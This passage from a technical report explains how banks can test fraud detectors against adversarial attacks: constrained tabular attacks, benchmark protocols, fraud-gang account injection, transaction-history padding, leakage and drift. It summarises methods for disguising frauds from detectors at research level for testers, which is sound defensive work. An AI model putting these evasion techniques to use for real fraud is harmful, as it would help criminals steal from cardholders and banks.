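The 94% figure excludes the frauds that FGSM failed to disguise. The test data should contain about 98 frauds, and logistic regression originally caught about 90 of them. Only about 38% of those 90 got past the random forest.

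The attack may also have been weaker than it should have been. Recall stayed at 0.56 even when FGSM moved the records further, and Fok and colleagues suggest the records may have become too unrealistic. But in logistic regression, every further step in the right direction lowers the fraud score, so recall should eventually reach zero. A rounding error could explain the plateau. When the model gives a fraudulent transaction a score of almost exactly 1, the computed gradient can round to zero, and FGSM then leaves the record unchanged.

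A more serious problem is that FGSM moved every column by 2.2, including the 28 blended ones, with no validity rules, so the altered records may not match any possible payment. The experiment still shows that two very different models can share a weakness. The 13.6% from the production system better indicates what a fraudster might achieve, though it too is only one result.

An attack that searches the substitute model less thoroughly can transfer better. On malware data, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found that FGSM's transfer scores from a neural network to a random forest were 19% higher on average than PGD's, because PGD's repeated steps had fitted the altered records too closely to the substitute. Testers should try both attacks.

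### What makes an altered record valid

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four types of rule, which apply to payments as follows:

- **Fixed fields:** a thief cannot change the country that issued the card.
- **Ranges:** an amount must be above zero.
- **Types:** a count must be a whole number, and a card has exactly one brand.
- **Relationships:** the amount in euros must equal the original amount multiplied by the exchange rate.

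A record can look statistically normal and still break such rules. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues) gives the example of an altered loan application in which the term rises from 24 to 31.3 months and the applicant's age falls from 64 to 58.6. Both new values are ordinary, but lenders rarely offer loans of 31.3 months, and an applicant with an identity document cannot lower their age by five years.

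Restricting which fields an attack can change is not enough either. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) did this but lists the lack of full feasibility rules among its limitations.

How a test treats invalid records can reverse its conclusion. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a tree model that detects network intrusions. HopSkipJump changed 82% of the model's decisions, but it entered numbers as high as 247,739 in columns that can only hold 0 or 1. When the software corrected such values after the search, 43% of decisions still changed. A2PM, which follows the structure of tabular data, changed 89%.

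Silva and colleagues combine the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100 that gives invalid records very little weight. In the worst case, the model scored 73 against the uncorrected attacks and 13 against the valid ones. A bank that ran only the uncorrected attacks and ignored the invalid results would have thought the model was safe.

An attack can also obey every rule but be too weak to test a model well. On LCLD, a dataset of Lending Club loans, Simonetto and colleagues compared an older gradient-based attack with their own, CAPGD, under the same rules. The older attack left one neural network's accuracy unchanged at 68.3%, while CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%. CAPGD adjusts its step size and repairs the record after each step. CAA, a stronger attack, adds an evolutionary search that repeatedly mutates records and keeps the best. The search needs no gradient, so it also works on decision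 trees.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 neural networks. On LCLD, five networks with ordinary training had similar accuracy without an attack (66% to 70%), but their accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 54%. Among networks with ordinary training, resistance to unconstrained attacks was unrelated to resistance to attacks that obey the rules of the data, so an unconstrained test would be little help in choosing between these networks.

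A tester can write the rules by hand or extract them from data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes CaFA, an attack that looks for relationships in the data, checks altered records against them with a logic solver, and repairs those that fail. A rule found this way may reflect a coincidence. If no customer in the data has spent over €300 at a petrol station, the software might treat such a payment as impossible, although a thief could make one. Staff who know the payment system should check each extracted rule.

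### FraudBench's protocols

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to measure how far the result of an attack depends on the way the test handles validity rules. They ran CAPGD on the same neural networks and records under several protocols:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack can produce any record within a set distance of the original, and every record counts.
- **Filtered afterwards:** the attack is the same, but a checker discards altered records that break a rule.
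- **Constraint-aware, with projection:** the software repairs the record after every step of the attack.
- **Constraint-aware, with projection and a mutability mask:** the software also cancels any change to an input that the attacker does not control.

On LCLD, the projection recalculates the monthly instalment from the terms of the loan:

instalment = *L* · *r*(1 + *r*)^*t* / ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1),

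where *L* is the amount of the loan, *r* the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the projection repairs categories. The software stores a card's brand as several columns, with a 1 for the right brand and a 0 for the others. If an attack turns these into 0.9 and 0.1, the projection sets the largest value back to 1 and the rest to 0.

The mask is a list with a 1 for each input the attacker can change and a 0 for every other input. At every step, the software multiplies the proposed changes by the mask, so changes to frozen inputs become zero.

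In an invented example, the formula gives an instalment of $332.14 for a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. The borrower has eight credit accounts, all open, and the model predicts default. One step of the attack proposes a smaller loan, an instalment of $320, and 8.4 open accounts.

| Version of the record | Loan | Instalment | Open accounts | Total accounts | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
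| Original | $10,000 | $332.14 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Unconstrained step | $9,400 | $320.00 | 8.4 | 8 | No |
| Step with projection | $9,400 | $312.21 | 8.4 | 8 | No |
| Step with projection and mask | $9,400 | $312.21 | 8 | 8 | Yes |

The unconstrained record breaks two rules because the instalment does not match the loan and the borrower has more open accounts than total accounts. The filter would discard the record. The projection corrects the instalment but leaves the impossible number of open accounts. The mask restores the original number because it comes from a credit bureau, whose data the borrower cannot edit. The borrower cannot edit the instalment either, but it still has to change because the lender calculates it from the loan amount.

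If the model predicts repayment for all three altered versions, the unconstrained protocol counts a success. Neither the filter nor the projection alone produces a valid success, but the projection and mask together produce one.

### What the attacks achieved

The table gives the number of valid records whose decision changed, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Filtered afterwards | Projection | Projection and mask |
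|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On LCLD, filtering the results of an attack that ignored the rules would have left about four valid successes, while an attack that followed the rules found more than 2,800. Filtering can only keep the valid records that an attack happens to produce, and the first attack was not designed to produce any.

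Earlier methods could do better than the 3.7 suggests. The published version of CAPGD already repairs records as it runs, so the unconstrained version must have had this feature switched off. The comparison is still a fair warning to anyone who plans to filter the output of an image attack.

PR-AUC, the summary of detection quality across all thresholds, gives a different picture.

| Dataset | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtered afterwards | Projection | Projection and mask |
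|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

On Sparkov, the unconstrained attack reduced PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005, slightly worse than random scoring, but produced no valid alterations. A reader would conclude from the PR-AUC alone that the detector was useless against attack, or from the count of valid alterations alone that it was safe. The constraint-aware attack produced a result between these extremes, with a PR-AUC of 0.501 and 13 valid changes of decision when the mask was on.

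The LCLD model was weak even before any attack. Its PR-AUC was 0.308, while random scoring would give about 0.20 because 20% of the borrowers defaulted. Small changes are more likely to reverse a decision when the model can barely separate borrowers who default from those who repay, so the count of 2,832 is weak evidence of how a good payment detector would perform.

### Why a mask can raise or lower the count

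When Zeng and colleagues added a mask to projection, the number of valid inputs that changed the model's decision on LCLD rose from 2,071 to 2,832, even though a mask leaves the attacker fewer options. The number rose because the valid share of all changed decisions went from 73% to 100%. The attack itself did not become noticeably stronger, as their figures imply about 2,829 changed decisions in total with projection alone and 2,832 with the mask.

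The projection on LCLD repaired only the instalment, so the attack could still break other rules, as in the example with 8.4 open accounts. The mask probably prevented such violations by freezing the credit bureau's fields. Altering only the borrower's own fields changed just as many decisions.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask reduced the number of changed decisions from about 198 to about four. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model relied mainly on inputs that an attacker could not change. This should reassure a bank only if the mask is right, because a mask that wrongly freezes an input makes the detector look safer than it is. The mask was deliberately conservative, and most IEEE-CIS fields are anonymised, which makes it hard to tell which ones an attacker controls.

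### Which model looks most robust

CAPGD needs a gradient, so Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack to compare the neural network with XGBoost and with an ensemble that averages the scores of three models. Applying the filter reversed the ranking of the models on IEEE-CIS.

| Model | PR-AUC, unconstrained | PR-AUC, filtered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
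| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |

On LCLD, the best model changed from XGBoost to the ensemble when the protocol changed. On Sparkov, XGBoost came first under both protocols. A bank could therefore buy a different model depending on which protocol its testers used.

The ranking in the filtered column probably shows mostly which model performs best without an attack, not which is most robust. In the CAPGD experiments, almost none of the altered IEEE-CIS and Sparkov records were valid, so discarding the invalid ones should have left almost nothing to score. But the filtered PR-AUCs, 0.433 and 0.626, are identical to those without an attack, which suggests that the software restored the original record whenever the altered one was invalid.

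The unconstrained ranking is not much more useful. Random scoring would give a PR-AUC of about 0.035 on IEEE-CIS, so the attack left all three models with little or no ability to find fraud. Neither column shows which model would best withstand valid attacks.

### How far to trust the benchmark

To save computing time, Zeng and colleagues used 10% of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that. CCFD contains 492 frauds, so its test split holds only about ten, and each missed fraud lowers recall by about ten percentage points. CAPGD changed no decisions on CCFD, but an attack that fails on all ten frauds could still plausibly have a true success rate as high as 26%. The other test splits contain more frauds, roughly 155 for Sparkov and 410 for IEEE-CIS.

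FraudBench counts any changed decision, even when the detector starts flagging a legitimate payment. On Sparkov, Square Attack changed the neural network's decisions on 163 payments, more than the number of frauds in the test split, so some of those payments must have been legitimate. A fraudster gains nothing from having a legitimate payment flagged, so a test of evasion should start only with frauds that the detector currently stops.

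Each input could change by at most 0.1 in the processed data, which for a numerical field means a tenth of a standard deviation. If payment amounts have a standard deviation of €200, the attacker can change an amount by up to €20. The same limit applied to every input, however difficult or expensive it would be to change in practice.

This limit also affects categories. An attack could lower the Visa column from 1 to 0.9 and raise the Mastercard column from 0 to 0.1, but the projection would then restore Visa because it still had the largest value. If the limit applied to these columns as described, the constraint-aware attack could never switch a category that the projection repaired. A thief can switch the category by using another card, and in the IEEE-CIS experiment by Kireev and colleagues, cheap category changes reversed many correct decisions. The small counts on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov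 may therefore understate the danger.

XGBoost was tested only against Square Attack, either without constraints or with a filter applied afterwards, so the main finding has not been tested on the type of model that many banks use. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It used attacks that follow validity rules, including CAA, to fool tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on artificial tables. Some of the altered records also fooled random forests and XGBoost, so trees are not immune to valid attacks. However, the data concerned loans, phishing websites and hospital patients, not payments.

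The choice of search method also greatly affected the results for tree models. On CCFD, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump normally has no fixed limit on how far it can move an input from the original, so it may have made much larger changes. Even so, reporting only the Square Attack result would have made the model look far more robust.

### A procedure for testers

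1. Write down the validity rules and run them on recent genuine payments. If a rule rejects a real payment, correct the rule.
2. Turn the threat model into a mask for each attacker. Mark inputs that the bank calculates, such as a card's 24-hour count, so that the software updates them after each change.
3. Collect several hundred confirmed frauds that the detector currently stops.
4. Choose searches that suit the model. For a neural network, use a gradient-based search such as CAPGD. For trees, use Square Attack, HopSkipJump and an evolutionary search. Add an attack through a substitute for either type.
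5. Run each search against the whole detector, including its hand-written rules and the thresholds it will use in service. At every step, apply the mask, make the change, recalculate dependent inputs and repair the record before scoring it. Allow changes of category.
6. Check the final records with separate software, then send a sample through a test copy of the payment system. A mistake in the repair step could otherwise go unnoticed.
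7. Make random valid changes of similar size to the same frauds. If these succeed as often as the search, the detector is unstable even without a clever attacker.
8. Repeat the test with different random starting points and twice as many attempts. If the success rate is still rising, the search stopped too early.

The results need to appear together, because any one number can be misleading by itself. In the invented example below, a detector stops 400 of 500 confirmed frauds before the attack.

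| Number to report | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before the attack | 400 of 500 (80%) | Gives the starting point |
| Altered frauds accepted, valid or not | 150 of 400 | Shows how often the search fooled the model |
| Valid altered frauds accepted | 120 of 400 (30%) | Measures realistic evasion; the 30 invalid records point to a fault in the repair step |
| Recall after valid attacks | 280 of 500 (56%) | Shows what the bank would still catch |
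| Valid successes without the mask | 190 of 400 | Shows the risk if attackers control more than expected |
| Successes from random valid changes | 20 of 400 | Shows how much the search contributed |
| PR-AUC before and after valid attacks | 0.61 and 0.38 | Shows whether moving the threshold could help |
| Typical attempts per success | 40 | Allows comparison with the attacker's supply of cards |
| Value of the accepted frauds | €31,000 | Gives the loss in money |

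Zeng and colleagues call the share of successful attacks that are valid the filtered success rate. It should not be the headline figure, because it can be high even when few attacks succeed. In the example it is 80% (120 of 150), although only 30% of the frauds got through. On IEEE-CIS with the mask on, it was 100%, although only about four decisions had changed.

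## Testing detectors that read account networks and transaction sequences

The attack searches described so far alter one payment record and leave everything else unchanged. This is a weak test of a detector that also reads linked accounts or earlier payments, because a fraudster can change these while keeping every individual record ordinary.

### How surroundings enter the score

A graph model combines an account's own attributes with those of its neighbours, the accounts it shares payments, devices or addresses with. In a simplified version, each account starts with a suspicion value between 0 and 1, and its score is half its own value plus half the average of its neighbours' values. Suppose a gang receives scam money in an account with a value of 0.5 and four neighbours at 0.9. The account's score is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, above the flagging threshold of 0.6. The gang then opens six accounts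 that behave normally, each with a value of 0.1, and sends a few euros from each to the first account. The neighbours' average falls to 0.42 and the score to 0.46, so the detector accepts the account. Real models learn the weights and repeat the averaging, so neighbours of neighbours also affect the score.

A sequence model reads a customer's payments in order. Some models update a running summary after each payment, while transformers compare all past payments with one another. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a Visa model that takes up to 512 past transactions, enough to cover more than two years for most cardholders. A sequence model may score a €380 order as suspicious after two €4 payments but as normal after a month of groceries.

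A single record may reveal little about organised abuse. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han et al., 2025) studied customers who abuse discounts on Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform. In one case, each customer could buy only two packs of subsidised drinks, so a dealer organised 96 users, who placed 183 orders in a week for resale, or about two each. The pattern appears only when the orders are compared, because many came within the same half-hour, from the same place or through the same shared link.

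### Hiding a gang by adding accounts

Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, tested this kind of attack with a method called MonTi. The attacker can add accounts to the graph but cannot edit existing ones. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a substitute graph model on the original graph and some of its labels.
2. Among the accounts near the gang, select those most useful to connect to.
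3. Use a transformer to generate the attributes and links of all the new accounts together.
4. Adjust the transformer until the substitute model scores the gang's members as legitimate.

Earlier methods mostly added accounts one at a time and gave each the same number of links. MonTi limits the total number of links and can give some accounts more than others.

Three of the five datasets Choi and colleagues used involve fraud: fake news articles (GossipCop-S), spam reviews (YelpChi) and medical insurance claims (LifeIns). The other two are general benchmarks for graph models. The table shows the share of gang members that three purpose-built fraud detectors missed before and after the attack. The substitute was a simpler, general-purpose model.

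| Dataset | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48% → 88% | 56% → 89% | 22% → 41% |
| Spam reviews | 30% → 56% | 59% → 94% | 28% → 30% |
| Insurance claims | 16% → 19% | 16% → 20% | 16% → 27% |

Some of these detectors performed poorly even before the attack, so the increase in their miss rate is a better measure of the attack's effect than the final rate. On insurance claims, the closest of the three datasets to payments, the increase was between 2 and 12 percentage points. General-purpose graph models did far worse on the same claims. One went from missing 17% to missing all of them when the attacker's substitute model had the same design.

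The attack was not always strongest when the substitute model had the same design as the detector. On spam reviews, PC-GNN missed 70% of gang members when the substitute was also PC-GNN, but 94% when it was the simpler model. Testing a detector only with attacks developed on a substitute of the same design could therefore underestimate how vulnerable it is.

Much of the effect remained with less carefully designed accounts. On fake news, CARE-GNN still missed 78% when the new accounts copied the attributes of randomly chosen existing ones, and 80% when they had designed attributes but random links. Both versions are easier to build than the full attack and make a sensible first test.

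Larger gangs benefited more. CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48% to 59% for the smallest gangs and from 55% to 99% for the largest. But the number of added accounts grew with the size of the gang and its neighbourhood, up to a cap, so the experiment does not separate the effect of gang size from the effect of adding more accounts.

Payment networks have the same basic weakness, because a gang can open accounts and create links by sending small sums to strangers. However, the experiment's percentages do not carry over to payments, because its attacker knows the whole graph, which is plausible for public reviews but not for a bank's records. Opening a bank account also requires an identity check, and some links, such as sharing a device with an honest customer, are hard to fake. MonTi keeps numerical attributes within the range found in the data but does not enforce relationships between attributes,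 so some of the accounts it adds might be impossible.

### Checking whether an account fits its surroundings

One possible defence is to look for accounts that do not match their neighbours. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, propose a detector that needs no fraud labels. It averages the attributes of an account's neighbours, reversing any attribute that tends to be high when the neighbours' is low. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns which combinations of values are common, then evaluates the account with and without this context:

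context boost = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*, *c*),

where *x* is the account's attributes, *c* is its neighbours' average and *F* is lower for more familiar combinations. A large boost means that the neighbours make the account more plausible. On a graph of Ethereum wallets called XBlock, a typical legitimate wallet had a boost of 1,046 and an injected fraud had 28. The detector flags any account whose boost is lower than that of about 95% of the accounts assumed to be legitimate.

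Bayram and Cordy tested four attacks on XBlock and on a graph of Reddit users, some of them banned.

| Attack | Attributes | Neighbours | Caught on XBlock | Caught on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated injection | Fraudulent | Random values | 100% | 97.2% |
| Feature camouflage | Legitimate | Random values | 100% | 98.2% |
| Sybil attack | Fraudulent | 50 decoy accounts added | 100% | 100% |
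| Relation camouflage | Fraudulent | Ten best-connected legitimate accounts added | 96.8% | 88.2% |

The XBlock figure for the Sybil attack comes from a separate run on the same data. The first two attacks are easy to catch because no real account has neighbours made of random numbers. Relation camouflage is the most realistic attack for payments, and it was the hardest to detect.

The detector responds to missing context rather than to fraud itself. When Bayram and Cordy gave fraudulent wallets the context of legitimate ones, their combined measure of detection and stability fell from 0.94 to 0.11. A thief who takes over an established account inherits the same kind of context. Recruited customers also have it. In the cases Li and colleagues studied, 82% of the participants were ordinary users who also shopped legitimately. Conversely, a genuine new customer with no links yet could be mistaken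 for a fraud, because their context boost would be zero, much like that of an injected fraud.

The 5% false-positive target is also high for payments. About 0.7% of XBlock's wallets are labelled as phishing, so even a detector that caught all of them would be right about only one in eight of the wallets it flagged.

The detector learns from accounts that nobody has reported, and some of those will be fraudulent. To measure the effect, Bayram and Cordy mixed known frauds into the data assumed legitimate, including the part used to set the threshold.

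| Fraud in the XBlock data assumed legitimate | Relation camouflage caught | Legitimate accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 4.6% |
| Natural level (0.8%) | 85.6% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 68.2% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 39.0% | 2.7% |

Part of the fall from 80.5% to 39.0% probably comes from the threshold. If a tenth of the accounts used to set it are fraudulent, many of the lowest boosts belong to frauds, and the threshold becomes more lenient. The share of legitimate accounts flagged also fell, which fits this explanation. Manually checking the accounts used to set the threshold might therefore recover some of the loss. On Reddit, the same contamination made almost no difference (65.5% and 66.0%).

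The clean model in this experiment caught 80.5% of relation camouflage on XBlock, while the one in the main test caught 96.8%. The two models were trained on different splits of the data, so a bank should repeat such a test on several splits before relying on one figure.

### Padding a transaction history

Fraudsters can also hide a fraudulent payment among harmless activity. In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, Guo, Li and colleagues attacked the detector that the shopping site Taobao used in 2019 to find fake purchases meant to promote a seller's goods. Its inputs included counts of how often a buyer interacted with each category of goods, normally over the past 30 days. The attack could only add activity, such as putting items in a basket. Small additions reduced average precision, a measure similar to PR-AUC, from nearly 90% to as low as 20%. The attacker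 needed access to the model's internals to choose the additions, but they were easy to produce because malicious services already ran scripts that imitated browsing.

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, attacked models that read purchases in order. Some attacks only added purchases to the end of a history, which is all most customers can do. On credit-default data, where histories averaged 268 transactions, the model's accuracy was 0.86. After six added purchases, it was 0.14 when the attacker had the model itself, 0.44 when the attacker had a substitute of the same design, and 0.64 when the substitute had a different design. The comparison with 0.86 is approximate because the paper's formula for accuracy under attack counts unchanged predictions, while its text describes correct ones. On another dataset, the amount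 spent on an added purchase made little difference.

A second model could tell the padded histories from real ones with at least 96% accuracy. But half of its test cases were attacks, so a larger share of its alarms would be false where padding is rare.

A later competition gave a less alarming result for models the attacker cannot see. In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) had 58 participants try to mislead another credit-default model by changing up to ten transactions in each client's history of at least 300. With full access to the model, the best attack reduced the area under the ROC curve from about 0.69 to 0.25. Random scoring gives 0.5, so the attacked model tended to rank defaulters as safer than other clients. Even the leading attacks had only a slight effect on unseen models built by rival participants. Those models had been designed to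 resist attack, which may explain much of the difference from the results of Fursov and colleagues.

Neither credit-default experiment tested a model that approves payments, and both predate the large foundation models that payment firms now train on transaction histories. One of these models, PRAGMA, learned from 24 billion banking events, according to *CADENCE* (2026). *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another at the payment company Ant International, with about 7 billion parameters. When allowed to flag 0.5% of payments, the Ant International model caught 29.8% of the risky ones, while gradient-boosted trees with the same limit caught 7.4%. These figures measure detection in ordinary traffic, so a bank that adopts such a model should run its own attack tests.

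The Antom model reads separate histories for the user, card and device, so a test should start by padding each one separately and then all three together. The model also computes its graph information offline and only looks it up when a payment arrives, so a gang that creates links and moves money between two updates might act before the graph shows the change.

Realistic test sequences also have to react to the detector. A thief whose card is declined may try another card or a smaller amount, which the attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* could not do within one continuing history. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to generate such sequences. Its software learns from real fraud which choices tend to follow a success or a decline. It selects each payment from 64 candidates, 48 based on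 changes seen in real sequences and 16 that are more exploratory. A simulated payment system responds, and the response influences the next choice.

In one real sequence that He and colleagues analysed, the fraudster rapidly retried the same amount on several cards, then switched to a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones. The team built a generator that imitates known fraud to produce extra training data, but a bank could use the same approach for tests. Because the generator imitates known fraud, the bank would also need attacks that actively search for weaknesses.

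### Honest customers beside a fraud ring

A model that looks for groups can flag people who only look like a group. PromoGuardian links users who buy the same product on the same day and share something else, such as a shop, location or promotion. It then looks for users with unusually strong links. On two weeks of Meituan data, it had 91% precision and 70% recall, but wrongly flagged about 8,400 users.

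Li and colleagues examined these errors in the ten largest groups. All ten shops involved had real fraud at the time, and the honest users had bought from them. Of these users, 92% had bought the popular goods that the fraudsters were targeting, and 79% had made fewer than five transactions in the period. With so little history, one carton of discounted milk could dominate a customer's links. Comparing the 92% with the share of all customers who bought such goods would make it more informative, since milk, oil and beer are popular anyway.

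Meituan's hand-written rules prevented most of the harm. They are based on purchase frequency and spending, and they rated only 479 of the wrongly flagged users as medium risk. A test of the graph model alone would have overstated the number of customers affected. A bank without such rules, or with stricter ones, could decline many more customers.

PromoGuardian missed frauds for a different reason, usually that the group was small. Of the missed frauds, 85% involved groups of fewer than ten people. The largest missed group had 26 members, who split up across five shops and kept changing partners. Because MonTi helped large gangs most and PromoGuardian missed mainly small ones, a bank should test its detector against gangs of both sizes.

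### A recipe for group and sequence tests

The tester should choose the unit of attack first, because it determines what the attacker can change and what counts as success. The budgets below are invented examples.

| Unit | What the tester changes | Example budget | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Its recent payments and links | Ten added payments of up to €5 over two weeks | Fraud accepted from that account |
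| Group | The number of new accounts, their attributes and their links | Five new accounts for a ring of 20, with three links each | Money the ring moves before the bank freezes its accounts |
| Sequence | The amount, timing, shop, card and device of each payment, after seeing the last response | 30 attempts with five cards | Money stolen before the last card is blocked |
| Honest neighbours | Nothing | None | Legitimate customers newly flagged because of the simulated ring |

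The procedure for single records still applies, starting with confirmed frauds that the whole detector stops. For each unit, the tester should also:

1. Rebuild the graph after each change, because a new link changes the inputs of both accounts.
2. Score all the accounts involved, including honest ones nearby.
3. Compare the attack with one that uses randomly chosen attributes and links.
4. Repeat the attack at half and double the budget, with rings of about 5, 25 and 100 accounts.
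5. Try splitting a large ring into small groups that rarely meet.

The attack budget should cover the whole ring. If each of 20 accounts is allowed ten payments, the ring can make 200, and the detector will look weaker than it would against a real gang. What happens after the first alert also matters, because an attack that hides 19 of 20 accounts may still fail if investigators trace the links from the one they catch.

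### Splits that keep linked accounts together

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training, which makes its test score too high. Linked accounts make this more likely. If a random split puts 15 members of a fraud ring in the training data and five in the test data, the model may recognise the five by a device they share with the others. Its score would then overstate how well it detects rings that were not in the training data.

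Splitting the data by time prevents some of this. Li and colleagues trained PromoGuardian on the first week of data and tested it on the second, and He and colleagues also split their data in time order. But a customer or ring active in both periods still appears in both the training and test data. This overlap is realistic for existing customers, but it means the test gives little evidence of how well the detector would catch a new ring. Choi and colleagues leave for future work a test on accounts and links that neither the detector nor the attack saw during training.

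A bank can run one test on all later payments and another on only the later payments from groups of accounts with no strong link to the training data. Strong links include a shared device, card or receiving account. To form the groups, the tester joins accounts connected by strong links and keeps each group on one side of the split between training and test data. Shopping at the same supermarket should not count as a strong link, or almost every customer would end up in one group.

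The graph for each test payment should contain only links that existed when the payment arrived. Simulated attacks need similar care. He and colleagues drew the attack patterns only from the training data and gave each simulated fraudster new identifiers, so no simulated payment entered a real customer's history.

Several signs suggest leakage:

- **Recall falls sharply on unseen groups.** Suppose it is 90% with a random split, 83% on later payments and 60% on later payments from unseen groups. Some of the fall may be genuine, because new accounts have less history, so the tester should compare accounts of similar age.
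- **A model given only identifiers and links does well.** It has no information about amounts or behaviour, so it is probably recognising known accounts and their associates.
- **A few accounts produce most of the gain.** Han and colleagues checked this by removing the accounts with the highest concentration of fraud. The benefit of pretraining barely changed, from 34.5% to 34.2%. A large drop would have suggested that the model had mainly learned to recognise those accounts.
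- **Recall is much higher for frauds linked to a known fraudster.** This may be useful in service, but the bank should report the two groups separately, because a new ring starts without such links.

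## Testing decisions whose right answer depends on context

In an attack test, the tester starts with a fraud and disguises it. But a detector can wrongly decline a stranded traveller's ticket purchase or approve a scam victim's transfer even when the payment record is accurate. The tester then has to find out which circumstance should have changed the decision, and why it didn't.

### Three causes of context-dependent error

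The model's inputs may not include the circumstance that determines the right answer. If an issuer has no data on cancelled flights, no amount of training on its existing records will teach the model about them.

The detector may also have the information but give it the wrong weight. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from online bank account applications. Fraudsters tend to pose as older people, who get larger credit lines, but use fake email addresses. A suspicious email address is therefore stronger evidence of fraud when the applicant claims to be older, and a model that gives it the same weight at every age will misjudge some applicants.

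Finally, the meaning of a circumstance may have changed since the model was trained. An order placed by software was good evidence of a bot using stolen cards when nearly all genuine customers placed their own orders. Such an order may now come from an AI agent shopping for the cardholder.

Each cause needs a different remedy: new data for a missing circumstance, a different model or better training for a wrong weight, and more recent examples for a changed meaning.

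### The error no model can avoid

Suppose a card issuer receives two €180 payments from the same Lisbon bar at 1.40 a.m., each on a Belgian card with no history abroad. A tourist made one, and a thief with a stolen card made the other. The payment records are identical, so the detector will make the same decision on both and be wrong about one of them.

The general formula is

unavoidable error = E[min(P(fraud | *x*), P(legitimate | *x*))],

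where *x* is everything the detector knows about a payment and E is the average over all payments. For any given record, the best a detector can do is choose the more likely label, so it is wrong as often as the less likely label is true. For the two payments in Lisbon, both probabilities are ½, so the unavoidable error is 50%.

In practice, more of these payments come from tourists than from thieves. Suppose the issuer sees 1,000 payments with this record, of which 100 are fraudulent. Accepting them all causes 100 errors and declining them all causes 900, so the lowest possible error rate is 10%. Now suppose the issuer also learns where each cardholder's phone is.

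| | Phone in Lisbon | Phone elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Fraudulent | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The detector can accept the payments in the first column, making 5 errors, and decline those in the second, making 50, which reduces the unavoidable error to 5.5%. A better model could not have achieved this without the extra information.

The formula gives missed frauds and false declines equal weight, although their costs differ. It also relies on probabilities that nobody knows exactly. A tester can estimate them by grouping payments with similar records, but broad groups make the unavoidable error look too large, and narrow ones contain too few frauds for a reliable estimate. The formula applies only when the detector must accept or decline. If the detector refers the payment instead, the bank can ask the cardholder about the missing circumstance.

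### Drift

Payments can change in two ways after training. In covariate shift, the mix of payments changes but P(fraud | *x*) stays the same. In July, for example, an issuer may see three times as many payments from Lisbon bars, each as risky as before. The model's estimates remain correct, but it makes more mistakes because more of the payments are hard to judge. In concept drift, P(fraud | *x*) itself changes, so a payment with the same record is now more or less likely to be fraud.

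Concept drift can occur even when criminals keep using the same methods. If thieves make 200 of the Lisbon payments instead of 100 and tourists still make 900, the probability of fraud for that record rises from 10% to 18%. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) lists other causes of drift in online shopping: genuine customers switch products after an advertising campaign, and fraudsters attack whatever is popular. At one Microsoft business, a fixed model performed worse on payments from outside its training period than on those from within it.

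Testers can see covariate shift as soon as payments arrive, but they usually can't see concept drift until the fraud labels arrive. Lucas and Jurgovsky describe a way to locate concept drift by training one model on old payments and another on recent ones, then studying the payments on which the models disagree. Two models trained on payments from the same period will also disagree sometimes, so the tester should measure that disagreement first.

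### How different one day is from another

Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, measured covariate shift without using fraud labels. Their data came from face-to-face payments on Belgian cards between 1 March and 31 May 2015. For every pair of the 92 days, they

1. took 20,000 payments from each day
2. trained a random forest to tell which day a payment came from
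3. tested it on 5,000 payments from each day
4. scored the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

If the forest cannot tell two days apart, people shopped in much the same way on both. A clustering algorithm used these scores to sort the days into four groups, which closely matched the calendar: ordinary working days, Saturdays and most Fridays, Sundays and public holidays, and weekdays in the Easter school holidays.

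Lucas and colleagues then gave a fraud detector the type of day as an extra input. They trained it on one week of payments, skipped a week to allow for late labels, and tested it on the week after that.

| Test week | PR-AUC without day type | PR-AUC with day type |
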